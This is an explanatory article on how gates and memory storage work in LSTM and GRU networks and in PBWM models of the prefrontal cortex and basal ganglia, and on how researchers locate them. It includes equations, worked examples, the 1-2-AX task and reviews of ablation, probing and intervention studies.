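# Gating and storage in recurrent memory networks, and how each is located

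## Writing, protecting and storing in a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as words, short slices of sound or musical notes, one step at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Each number is the activity of one unit, and at every step the network computes new activities from the current input and the previous state. A basic recurrent network has no other memory, so if the tenth word of a sentence depends on the first, the state must retain information about the first word through the eight words between them.

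Information therefore has to enter the state when it arrives, persist through the inputs that follow, and affect the output when the task requires it. Neuroscientists who model working memory often assign these functions to different brain structures, with the prefrontal cortex holding the content and the basal ganglia controlling when it changes. The equations of the long short-term memory network (LSTM) have a comparable separation, in which gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, set how much a unit takes in, keeps and passes on. But training determines the weights, so researchers have to test each trained network to find out whether some units hold content while others control access to it.

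### One weight with two jobs

The simplest recurrent network updates its state by the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training works out how the error at the output would change with each weight and moves the weight accordingly. When the relevant input came many steps earlier, the error signal has to travel back through all of those steps, and each one multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, set out the consequence for the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. As long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute size, the signal tends to vanish. Along a single path with weights of 1, at most about a millionth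 of it is left after ten steps. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) puts the reach of standard recurrent networks at 5 to 10 steps.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber began their remedy with a unit that connects to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and applies no squashing. With no other connections, the unit keeps its value indefinitely, and an error signal passes back through it undiminished. They named this loop the constant error carousel. But the unit needs other connections, and these create conflicting requirements. Suppose an input line carries a relevant signal first and irrelevant ones afterwards. The weight on that line should be large so that the relevant signal can switch the unit on, but close to zero so that later inputs cannot switch it off again. Training therefore pushes the weight in opposite directions.

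This is the input weight conflict. A matching conflict occurs on the output side, where a single outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value when the task requires it and keep that value from disturbing the units downstream at all other times. Both conflicts also occur with short delays, but long delays make them worse because the stored value needs protection for longer.

A gate removes the conflict by making the effective weight vary from step to step. At each step, the network computes the gate's value from the current input and the activity of other units, and multiplies the incoming signal by it. The weight can then stay large but have almost no effect except at one step.

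In the hardest of the distractor tasks in the 1997 paper, a network had to report the second symbol of a sequence after at least 1,000 further steps, most of them filled with random symbols. The LSTM learned this from about 49,000 training sequences when there were 1,000 different distractors. With only 50, so that each distractor recurred about 20 times in a sequence, it needed about 203,000. Older training methods failed even at lags of ten steps. One task in the paper, a first element of +1 or −1 followed by noise, is a less informative test, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that guessing weights at random solved it faster than the LSTM did. They also found that tasks differed in which kind of protection they needed. Some needed only input gates, while on another, which mixed easy short-range predictions with a harder long-range one, learning was slow without output gates.

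### The LSTM and GRU equations

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the LSTM unit by unit. In vector form, and with the constant bias terms $b$ that implementations usually include, the equations are

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
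$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, so each unit's gates act only on that unit. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new value that may be stored. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays. The sum of these two gated values is the cell state $c_t$, the unit's inner value. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state $h_t$, which is all that the rest of the network receives. In the version that Chung and colleagues used, each gate also gets a direct input from its own cell, so a unit's content can influence its gates even when the output gate is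 shut.

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Its cell state was the old value plus the gated candidate, which amounts to fixing $f_t$ at 1. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the forget gate as a way to erase the cell state, after finding that the standard LSTM failed on continual versions of the benchmark tasks, in which one sequence runs into the next. *Understanding LSTM* explains that the cell state tends to grow along such a stream until the cell can no longer memorise, and that nobody can reset it by hand when the stream has no marked ends. With a forget gate, a cell no longer holds its value by default, but only if the trained weights keep the gate close to 1.

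The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced for a translation system. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, again with biases left out, it has four equations:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
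$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When $r_t$ is near 0, the unit responds as if the current input were the first of the sequence. Cho and colleagues wrote the last equation the other way round, with $z_t$ multiplying the old state, so an update gate near 1 means "keep" in their paper and "overwrite" in the equation above. Anyone comparing gate recordings from two studies has to check which convention each follows.

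A GRU differs from an LSTM in two ways that matter when locating gates and stores. It has no separate cell state or output gate, so every unit exposes its full content to the rest of the network at every step. It also replaces whatever share of the old value it drops with the same share of the candidate. An LSTM unit can keep its whole value and add to it, with its input and forget gates both at 1, or let its value fade without writing anything, but a GRU unit can't do either with its update gate alone.

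### One cell worked by hand

Take a single LSTM unit and set its gates by hand. At step 0 a relevant signal arrives. The forget gate is at 0, which clears the old content, the input gate is at 1 and the candidate is 1 (tanh only approaches this value, but the difference is immaterial here). The cell state becomes 1. At step 1 a distractor arrives with a candidate of −1. The input gate is now nearly shut, at 0.01, and the forget gate is at 0.99, so

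$$c_1 = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98.$$

Nothing further arrives, and the network reads the cell at step 50. By then the cell state has shrunk by a factor of 0.99 another 49 times, to about 0.60. Had there been no distractor it would stand at $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. With a forget gate of 0.9 the corresponding figure is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005. A difference of 0.09 in one gate separates a usable memory from a negligible one. Other settings give these results:

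| Forget gate | Input gate after step 0 | Distractors of −1 | Cell state at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | none | 0.605 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | one, at step 1 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | at every step | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 1 | one, at step 1 | −0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | none | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | at every step | −0.094 |

A nearly shut input gate protects the memory well against one distractor but much less well against a long run of them. With a forget gate of 0.99 and a distractor at every step, the sign of the stored value flips after 69 steps. If the input gate is open, a single distractor wipes out the memory at once.

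The forget gate also has to be very close to 1, which requires a large input. The logistic function needs a summed input of about 4.6 to produce a value of 0.99. *Understanding LSTM* recommends starting the forget gate's bias at 1, so that a cell does not lose its content before it has learned anything. With no other input, that bias gives a gate of 0.73, which halves a stored value in a little over two steps, so long retention depends on what training adds.

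The output gate affects whether a stored memory is visible in the hidden state. If the gate stays at 0 through the delay and opens to 1 at step 50, the hidden state is 0 for 49 steps and then jumps to $\tanh(0.60)$, about 0.54. A researcher who recorded only the hidden state would find no trace of the memory during the delay, even though the cell state still contained it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

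A recurrent network's equations show whether it has gates, even before training. An LSTM has gates when its weights are still random, and the simple tanh network never has any. Saying that an LSTM "uses gates" therefore describes its design. Naming a component after a function does not guarantee that it performs that function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described an "abuse problem" early in training, when the network can reduce its error without storing anything over time. It may then use memory cells as constant offsets for other units, so that these cells store nothing about the sequence despite having all the components needed for storage.

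The term "gating unit" is ambiguous. In the 1997 paper, the gates were themselves units in the hidden layer, next to the memory cells. In the equations above, each unit has its own cell and three gates, so a layer of 650 units contains 650 cells and 1,950 gates. A "gating unit" may then mean a gate inside a unit, or a whole unit whose output opens and closes the gates of other units. "Gate-controlling unit" is a clearer name for the latter. The equations allow such units but don't require them. Through $U_i$, $U_f$ and $U_o$, every unit sends its output to every gate in the layer, including its own, and training determines whether this influence spreads evenly or comes mostly from a few units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined a language model in which one unit that followed sentence structure had exceptionally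 strong connections to the gates of two units carrying grammatical number. Most LSTMs could in principle work without a gate-controlling unit. Cho and colleagues expected each of their gated units to settle on its own time scale, since each has separate gates.

Lakretz and colleagues distinguish local, sparse and distributed storage by the fraction of active units that carry the information. Whether the content sits in single units or is spread over many can depend on how one divides the state. Single units are the natural choice because the equations list them separately, but the state also has directions that combine many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared the two descriptions in recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They tested whether they could disable either of two tasks without the other.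 The tasks, responding opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger, have no shared requirements. In tanh networks, choosing sets of units gave a separation index of 0.00, and a search for the best assignment of units reached only 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the state before dividing it raised the index to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. In networks with the softplus activation function, even a division by units reached 0.59.

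These figures concern the separation of two tasks and don't directly measure gating or storage. They show that analysing single units can miss a separation that exists across the population. A network might separate content from control in the same way, along different directions of one shared population.

The answers are also independent of one another. An LSTM might store a value in one cell while hundreds of units jointly set that cell's gates, or spread the value over hundreds of cells whose gates a single unit controls. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original design allowed something like the second arrangement. It grouped cells into blocks that shared one input gate and one output gate, because a single cell is poorly suited to storing an input that is a pattern over many lines.

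### What would show a division of labour

A store should carry the value throughout the delay. Its activity should differ between trials with different values to remember, from writing to reading, despite any distractors in between. A part that carries the value only briefly after the input, or only just before the response, is a relay into or out of the store.

A gating signal should depend on the timing of events, not on the stored value. It should be the same whether the stored number is 1 or −1, and change when the task moves from writing to holding and from holding to reading. Gates inside an LSTM do not necessarily meet this standard. In the scheme that Lakretz and colleagues describe for a unit dedicated to singular subjects, the input gate opens for a singular subject and stays shut for a plural one, so its activity controls writing but also depends on what is being written. Showing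 that gating and storage are separate requires varying value and timing independently and checking which of them a given signal follows.

Both criteria rest on observation, and activity can accompany a function without contributing to it. Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty with brain damage. If damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, the impaired function may simply be the harder of the two, and so the first to suffer from damage anywhere. A double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs function X and spares Y while damage to region B impairs Y and spares X, is stronger evidence than either half alone. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this reasoning to artificial networks.

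The double dissociation between gating and storage is hard to obtain because a memory task fails without either. For example, a network might have two cells, A and B, each holding a value, and one unit that keeps both cells' input gates near 0 and their forget gates near 1. If the gates fall back to 0.5, the logistic function's value at zero, when that unit is removed, less than a trillionth of either value remains after 50 steps. For practical purposes, this is the same as having removed the cells, so a test of recall at the end of a long delay cannot distinguish damage to gating from damage to storage.

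Testing recall of different items at different delays can distinguish the loss of the controlling unit from the loss of cell A. One step after writing, half of A's value remains without the controlling unit, but none remains without cell A. After 50 steps, B's value is intact without cell A but gone without the controlling unit. Immediate recall of A and delayed recall of B therefore show a double dissociation, provided that the experimenter tests both short and long delays and more than one stored item.

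### Ablation, probing and interchange interventions

Ablation means disabling part of a network and measuring what the network can no longer do. Lakretz and colleagues fixed one unit at a time to zero. Saha and colleagues disabled whole directions of the state by transforming the state vector, setting the chosen coordinates to zero and transforming it back at every step. In an early application to networks that classify inputs, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reported that removing some units harmed performance overall, while removing others affected only one class. Ablation shows that a network needs a part but not what the part does, and it can fail to identify a part if others do the same work.

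A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some piece of information from a network's activity while the network itself stays fixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of information present in networks. However, a network may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating probe results as hypotheses for interventions to confirm. In the hand-worked cell, for example, with a forget gate of 0.9 and no distractors, the value at step 50 is 0.005 or −0.005, depending on the input. A probe can multiply this value by a large weight and recover the sign perfectly,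 even though the difference may barely affect the network's own output.

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state on one input, the base, with the value that the same part takes on another input, the source. The network then runs on from the altered state, and the experimenter checks whether the output changes as predicted. *PLOT* (2026) and other recent work use the term "interchange intervention accuracy" for the share of base and source pairs on which it does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats "activation patching" as another name for the operation, and notes that some researchers also use that name for ablation. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives an example for networks that repeat a sequence from memory, in which the base is X d Y c and the source is b 4 a 1. If the experimenter has correctly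 located the contents of the first and third positions, copying them from the source to the base should make the network produce b d a c.

The same operation can distinguish a store from a gating signal, because copying them from one run to another has different effects. If the base run stores 1 and the source run stores −1, with identical timing, copying the source's cell state into the base run in the middle of the delay should change the answer to −1. Copying the output of a gate-controlling unit should change nothing, since it is the same in both runs. A second source run can be chosen in which the input at step 1, a distractor in the base run, is the relevant signal. Copying the controlling unit's output from that step into the base run should let the base run's own distractor enter the cell and overwrite the 1.

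## How models of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia divide the work

Working memory is the small set of items that a person keeps in mind for a few seconds. Some models of it place storage in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and gating in the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei at the base of the forebrain. These models start from the anatomy. Anatomists can tell brain structures apart before they know what those structures do, whereas a researcher studying a layer of identical LSTM units has no such starting point.

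Frank, Loughry and O'Reilly (2001), in *Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory*, reached this division by analogy with movement. They started from an account in which the frontal cortex prepares actions, and the basal ganglia detect the right moment for an action and release the brake on it. They proposed that the same kind of circuit, connected to other parts of the frontal cortex, allows the contents of memory to change. O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*, added a mechanism for learning when to make the change. Researchers call the resulting model PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory).

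### Stripes and the brake on updating

Neurons in PBWM's prefrontal cortex store an item by continuing to fire after the stimulus has gone. They form clusters called stripes, which the basal ganglia can update one at a time, so each stripe works as a memory slot. Each stripe has its own loop through the basal ganglia and back. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* (Schroll and Hamker, 2013) reports an estimate by Frank and colleagues that the human frontal cortex has around 20,000 such loops.

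Suppose the digit 1 appears on a screen and one stripe should store it. Before the digit arrives, the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit the thalamus, a structure that exchanges excitatory signals with the cortex. While this inhibition lasts, the digit can activate sensory areas but can't displace what the stripe already holds. The digit also activates the striatum, the main input nucleus of the basal ganglia. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa, 2013) estimates that between 5,000 and 10,000 cortical neurons converge on a single projection cell there. A cell can therefore respond to a broad combination of stimulus and context. If the combination calls for storage, "Go" cells in the striatum fire and inhibit the output neurons that belong to this stripe. Those neurons stop inhibiting the thalamus, the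 thalamus excites the stripe, and the stripe takes on the pattern for 1. It keeps that pattern after the Go cells stop firing.

Go cells therefore excite the cortex through two inhibitory connections in a row, a route called the direct pathway. "NoGo" cells begin the indirect pathway. They inhibit the external segment of the globus pallidus, a nucleus that otherwise inhibits the output nuclei. The output nuclei then fire more strongly, and the stripe keeps its old content.

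The physiology is compatible with this wiring. Schroll and Hamker review experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated the motor cortex and recorded from one of the output nuclei. Firing there rose after about 8 milliseconds, fell at about 21 and rose again at about 30. By blocking individual nuclei, the researchers traced the dip to the direct pathway and the second rise to the indirect one. The first rise came from the hyperdirect pathway, which skips the striatum. Striatal cells also contact small, well-defined areas of the output nuclei, which a signal to a single stripe would require, while the hyperdirect pathway acts broadly. These findings concern the motor cortex, so they show that the circuit could open a gate selectively, but not whether it does so for memory.

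The Go signal does not itself contain the digit. The content comes from the sensory cortex, and the same burst of Go firing would have stored a 2 if a 2 had been on the screen. Leaving out the details of the neurons, one can write the update of a stripe $s$ as

$$m_{s,t} = (1 - g_{s,t})\, m_{s,t-1} + g_{s,t}\, x_t,$$

where $m_{s,t}$ is the pattern in the stripe, $x_t$ is the incoming pattern, and $g_{s,t}$ is 1 for Go and 0 for NoGo. This has the same form as the state update of a GRU. But a GRU unit has a gate to itself, which is usually partly open, whereas all the neurons in a stripe share one gate that is either open or shut. A stripe therefore loses nothing over a delay, however long, until its next Go signal.

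### How dopamine trains the gate

If the prefrontal cortex guides behaviour by holding the right goals and facts, we still need to explain how the right ones got there. A central executive could select them, but then its choices need explaining too. Critics call such an unexplained inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, presented their work as an effort to break this agent down into specific mechanisms. In their PBWM model, whether an item enters memory depends on the strengths of synapses in the striatum, which depend on past reward.

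The teaching signal is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum and elsewhere. These neurons fire above their baseline rate when an animal gets more reward than it expected, and below it when the animal gets less. A simple expression for the signal at the moment of reward is

$$\delta = r - V,$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $V$ the reward expected. A burst of dopamine ($\delta > 0$) strengthens the cortical synapses onto active Go cells and weakens those onto active NoGo cells, which carry a different type of dopamine receptor. A dip does the opposite. If the model stores a digit, answers correctly and earns an unexpected reward of 1, then $\delta$ is 1 and the same digit becomes more likely to trigger Go next time. Once the model expects 0.9, the same reward gives a $\delta$ of only 0.1, so learning slows as performance becomes reliable.

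This rule has a timing problem common to recurrent networks. The model may have stored the digit several steps before the reward, and the Go cells responsible are no longer active when the reward arrives. To address this, O'Reilly and Frank divided the learning system into an actor, which opens the gates, and a critic, which learns which prefrontal contents tend to precede reward. Once the critic has linked a stored 1 with later success, storing a 1 is enough to cause a dopamine burst while the synapses that opened the gate can still change. A second problem is determining which of many stripes contributed to the reward. The model scales each stripe's dopamine signal by that stripe's gating activity, so a stripe with inactive gating learns little.

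PBWM removes the agent from the moment-to-moment control of memory. The modeller still chooses the number of stripes, gives each a gate and specifies what counts as reward. A learned gate also raises the problem of a regress, because something has to determine what the gate responds to.

### The 1-2-AX task, symbol by symbol

Frank and colleagues introduced a task, now called 1-2-AX, that a memory with a single gate handles badly. A person or network sees digits and letters one at a time and responds to each. If the most recent digit was 1, the target is an X directly after an A. If it was 2, the target is a Y directly after a B. Every other symbol requires the non-target response. The memory has to hold the digit across any number of letter pairs, but the first letter of each pair for only one step.

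Two stripes are enough if one stores digits and the other stores the first letter of each pair, as in the policy below. A trained model might allocate them differently.

| Symbol | Digit stripe | Letter stripe | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go, stores 1 | NoGo, empty | non-target |
| A | NoGo, keeps 1 | Go, stores A | non-target |
| X | NoGo, keeps 1 | NoGo, keeps A | **target** |
| B | NoGo, keeps 1 | Go, stores B | non-target |
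| Y | NoGo, keeps 1 | NoGo, keeps B | non-target |
| 2 | Go, stores 2 | NoGo, keeps B | non-target |
| A | NoGo, keeps 2 | Go, stores A | non-target |
| X | NoGo, keeps 2 | NoGo, keeps A | non-target |
| B | NoGo, keeps 2 | Go, stores B | non-target |
| Y | NoGo, keeps 2 | NoGo, keeps B | **target** |

The pair A, X appears twice with opposite answers, and so does B, Y, so letters alone can't solve the task. If both stripes shared one gate, opening it at the first A would replace the 1, and keeping it shut would lose the A. The trace also shows that a gating signal can depend on some content but not on other content. The digit stripe's gate behaves identically for 1 and 2, but it must respond differently to digits and letters.

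O'Reilly and Frank trained PBWM on this task and reported that it compared favourably with an LSTM and other recurrent networks that learn by backpropagation. That is an achievement for a model that learns from a form of reward, because backpropagation through time gives every weight in an LSTM a detailed error signal from later steps. The result is weaker evidence about which architecture is better, since learning speed depends heavily on how a network is trained. An LSTM, for instance, learns 1-2-AX much faster if it first practises simpler parts of the task. The comparison also measured learning, so it doesn't show how the networks organise their memories, which can differ even when two networks learn a task equally fast.

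### Output gating

In the trace above, both stripes influence the response at every step. This is harmless with two items but becomes a problem when memory contains several and only one is relevant. A later extension of PBWM adds output gating, in which additional circuits through the basal ganglia control which stored item can influence behaviour. An item can then stay in its stripe without affecting anything else until a cue indicates that it is needed.

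In the SIR2 task, each item to be remembered comes with one of two store cues, S1 or S2. A later recall cue, R1 or R2, indicates that the model should recall the item that came with the matching store cue. The cues come in an unpredictable order with distractors in between. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) describe how PBWM solves this task in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*. The input gates learn to send S1 items and S2 items to different stripes, and the output gates learn to open the stripe that matches the recall cue. Each stripe then acts as an address that the model can write to and read from separately.

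Kriete and Noelle (2011) compared this mechanism with the output gate of an LSTM and noted two differences. PBWM gates a whole stripe, while an LSTM gates single units. PBWM also learns through dopamine-based reinforcement, while an LSTM uses backpropagation through time, which they consider biologically implausible. Adding output gates made their model learn faster and greatly improved its systematic generalisation to new combinations of familiar elements.

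### Dopamine as the gate, and the loop as the store

In PBWM, dopamine trains the gate and the basal ganglia open it. Braver and Cohen proposed in 2000 that dopamine does both. In their account, a dopamine burst in the prefrontal cortex lets new information in and also drives learning, so the system gradually learns which stimuli should trigger the burst. O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues built a similar model in *Prefrontal Cortex and Dynamic Categorization* (2002), so some of PBWM's developers had used a dopamine gate before. The proposal is simpler than PBWM because one signal does two jobs, but that signal is not selective enough. Dopamine neurons broadcast to wide areas of cortex, and a burst that admits the letter A would also leave the stored digit open to being overwritten. Giving each stripe its own dopamine supply could solve this, but the model would then need something to direct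 the supply, a job PBWM gives to the striatum.

Schroll and colleagues disagree with PBWM about how memory is stored. In their model, as Helie and colleagues describe it, a prefrontal loop through the basal ganglia maintains the content, a second, motor loop selects responses, and the hyperdirect pathway resets the memory. The anatomical argument rests on a distinction between closed loops, which return to the area of cortex they came from, and open loops, which end in a different area. Schroll and Hamker argue that closed loops are well suited to keeping information and open loops to spreading it. In a closed loop, active cortical neurons excite the striatum, the striatum removes inhibition from the thalamus, and the thalamus excites the same cortical neurons again, so activity can circulate for as long as the memory has to last. The basal ganglia also have a part in maintenance in COVIS,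 a prominent model of how people learn categories.

The two models predict different effects of disabling striatal cells during the delay. In PBWM, the Go cells are needed only briefly, when an item is written, so disabling them afterwards should leave the item stored but impossible to replace. If the loop itself maintains the item, its striatal cells have to stay active throughout the delay, so disabling them partway through should erase it.

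Some findings in mice favour the loop. In a 2024 study whose title includes *The direct and indirect pathways*, researchers manipulated striatal cells of both pathways while mice remembered a visual stimulus, and observed opposite effects on behaviour. They note that all parts of the loop can show sustained activity during a delay, and suggest that the direct pathway may maintain the memory while the indirect pathway helps to clear items the animal no longer needs. PBWM's defenders can reply that, because the cortex drives the striatum, a memory held entirely in the cortex could keep striatal cells active without depending on them. Many such experiments also have the animal report its memory by licking to one side, so a manipulation during the delay may change a planned movement without affecting the memory.

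### Evidence from people

Evidence from brain damage comes closest to a double dissociation between gating and storage. Baier and colleagues (2010) compared the location of damage in stroke patients with their errors in working memory. Damage to the left basal ganglia made memory vulnerable to irrelevant information, while damage to the right prefrontal cortex made it difficult to keep more than a few items in memory. PBWM predicts this pattern. A loop that maintains content explains it less easily, because damage to the basal ganglia should then also reduce the number of items. However, PBWM does not explain why the two sites lie in opposite hemispheres, and a stroke that spares part of the basal ganglia may leave enough of a loop intact to maintain a few items.

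McNab and Klingberg (2008) imaged the brains of healthy volunteers and found that activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia rose before the volunteers had to filter out distractors. Activity in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, predicted how well they kept irrelevant items out of memory. This supports a gate in the basal ganglia, as Baier and colleagues' result does. But McNab and Klingberg located the store in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and counted the prefrontal cortex among the regions that control access to it, whereas Baier and colleagues assigned the prefrontal cortex to storage.

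Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank tried to separate input gating, output gating and response selection within one task, while recording electrical activity from the scalps of 30 participants with electroencephalography (EEG). Participants kept one letter and one symbol in mind. On each trial they saw a new letter or symbol in a coloured frame and reported whether it matched the remembered item of its category. A red frame meant they should then replace the remembered item with the new one, and a blue frame meant they should keep the old one. The frame colour, the category and the answer could each change independently from one trial to the next. A change of colour required a change in the input gate, a change of category required a different output gate, and a change of answer required a different response.

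All three kinds of switch slowed people down. Switching the input gate accounted for 78 percent of the relevant variance in response times (partial eta squared), switching the output gate for 65 percent and switching the response for 16 percent. When two gates switched together, the delay was shorter than the sum of the two separate delays, as expected if the processes run partly in parallel. The EEG signals for the three kinds of switch had different distributions over the scalp and began in sequence, but they overlapped between 410 and 470 milliseconds after the stimulus. After a switch of category, the EEG distinguished the two categories more clearly, which fits the idea that an output gate strengthens the item it selects.

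Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank derived these predictions from PBWM, and the results matched them. As they acknowledge, however, EEG does not reveal whether the basal ganglia took part, so the results can't show that those circuits did the gating. Attention could also explain the results attributed to the output gate. If people can focus on only one remembered item at a time, moving the focus from a letter to a symbol should take time whether or not a gate opens.

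In *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, Kessler and Verschooren (2025) question what the input gate controls. PBWM's gate is shut by default, so opening it should take more effort than letting it close, but experiments had often found the opposite. Kessler and Verschooren noticed that in three earlier experiments with pauses under two seconds between trials, closing the gate took 50 to 83 milliseconds longer than opening it, while earlier experiments with longer pauses had found no reliable difference. They then tested the effect of the pause directly in two experiments, with 20 and 39 participants. The task resembled the one just described, but participants remembered only one letter, X or O.

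The pause mattered mainly when people answered "different" twice in a row. In those trials, when the pause grew from one second to four, the extra time needed to close the gate fell from 371 to 201 milliseconds in the first experiment and from 412 to 156 in the second. Kessler and Verschooren explain this by automatic storage. To compare an O with a remembered X, a person has to attend to the O, and attention alone puts it into working memory. If the O should not replace the X, the person has to remove it, which takes up to about a second. If the next trial comes sooner and shows another O, the leftover O speeds up the response. Trials in which the gate stays shut are then unusually fast, so closing it looks slow by comparison.

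On this view, the gate controls whether an item takes on a role, in this case that of the letter to compare later ones with, rather than whether it enters memory. An earlier experiment by Kessler and colleagues also supports this view. When people had to remember only one letter, they responded faster on trials that required updating than on trials that did not. When they had to remember two letters, each tied to its own position on the screen, updating made them slower. Single items seem to need only attention, while linking items to roles seems to need a gate. The support is still limited, because Kessler and Verschooren found the importance of repeated "different" answers through exploratory analysis of their first experiment. Their second experiment reproduced the effect in those trials, but the overall test for a difference between sequences of answers was not significant (p = 0.10).

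PBWM can accommodate much of this, since a stripe is in effect a role. In the 1-2-AX trace, the digit stripe holds whichever digit currently applies, and a letter may well be active elsewhere in the brain without entering that stripe. However, the findings challenge the practice of treating any trace of an item in working memory as evidence that a gate has opened.

### Signatures to look for in an artificial network

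A probe that finds the letter O in a network's state one step after the O appeared may likewise have found an item that is present only briefly. Evidence for a slot must show that the item occupies a role and that the network can replace it in that role without disturbing neighbouring items.

The 1-2-AX task makes this testable with interchange interventions. Let the base run begin with 1, B and the source run with 2, A. Neither beginning leads to a target, whether the next symbol is X or Y. If a researcher has found separate slots for the digit and the letter, copying them one at a time should produce targets that neither run contains:

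| Copied from source to base | Resulting memory | Response to X | Response to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, B | non-target | non-target |
| digit slot | 2, B | non-target | **target** |
| letter slot | 1, A | **target** | non-target |
| both slots | 2, A | non-target | non-target |

If a network has an output gate, the stored item should be readable from the store throughout the delay, but changing it should not affect downstream units until the network receives a cue to use it. An experimenter who swaps the item before the cue and sees no immediate change in the output cannot conclude that the item is stored elsewhere, because the effect may appear only after the cue.

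The timing of gating activity in PBWM is a poor guide to its timing in an LSTM. PBWM's Go cells fire briefly, and the gate stays shut by default between bursts, whereas an LSTM keeps a memory only as long as a learned bias or other units hold its forget gate close to 1. A researcher who looked only for short bursts during writing could miss the units that protect the memory. For the same reason, removing a gate-controlling unit from an LSTM may destroy a stored value that would survive the loss of the Go cells in PBWM. The switch costs also have no direct counterpart in an LSTM, because it performs the same amount of computation at every step, whether or not its gates change.

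The larger difference is that O'Reilly and Frank designed the division of labour by hand. They built the stripes, the Go and NoGo cells and the connections between them, and gave the gating system a learning rule based on dopamine. Training only had to find a policy for using these parts. PBWM's success on 1-2-AX therefore shows that such a division is sufficient for the task, but not whether a network without one built in would develop it. Researchers have since studied that question in a transformer trained on a gating task.

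An LSTM could also solve 1-2-AX without separate slots. Its candidate depends on both the current input and the previous hidden state, so when an A arrives after a 1, the network can overwrite its entire memory with a pattern that means "1, then A". One gate for the whole memory would then be enough, because the new pattern still contains the digit. The interventions in the table would fail on such a network for any choice of units, even though it would always answer correctly.

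## What gates contribute, from theory and from retraining without them

The designer of an LSTM gives every unit three gates, much as O'Reilly and Frank built Go and NoGo cells into PBWM. One way to find out what such a part contributes is to train a version of the network from scratch without it and compare the results. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2018, when LSTMs were the standard networks for speech, handwriting and language, and most researchers who ran them wanted a simpler or better design.

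### Deleting one gate at a time

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect. Three variants each lacked one gate, which was fixed at 1. The tasks were classifying short slices of recorded speech, transcribing handwriting from pen movements and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. The best learning rate and number of units may differ between designs, so they tried 200 random settings for each design on each task, 5,400 training runs in all, and based their main comparison on the best tenth.

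Removing the forget gate made performance significantly worse on all three tasks: speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music. Removing the input gate or the output gate harmed speech and handwriting recognition but had no significant effect on music. A variant that set the forget gate to 1 minus the input gate, as in a GRU, did about as well as the standard LSTM on every task. Removing the tanh function that squashes the cell state before output did as much harm as removing the forget gate. Greff and colleagues suggest that without this function, a growing cell state can spread through the network and destabilise learning.

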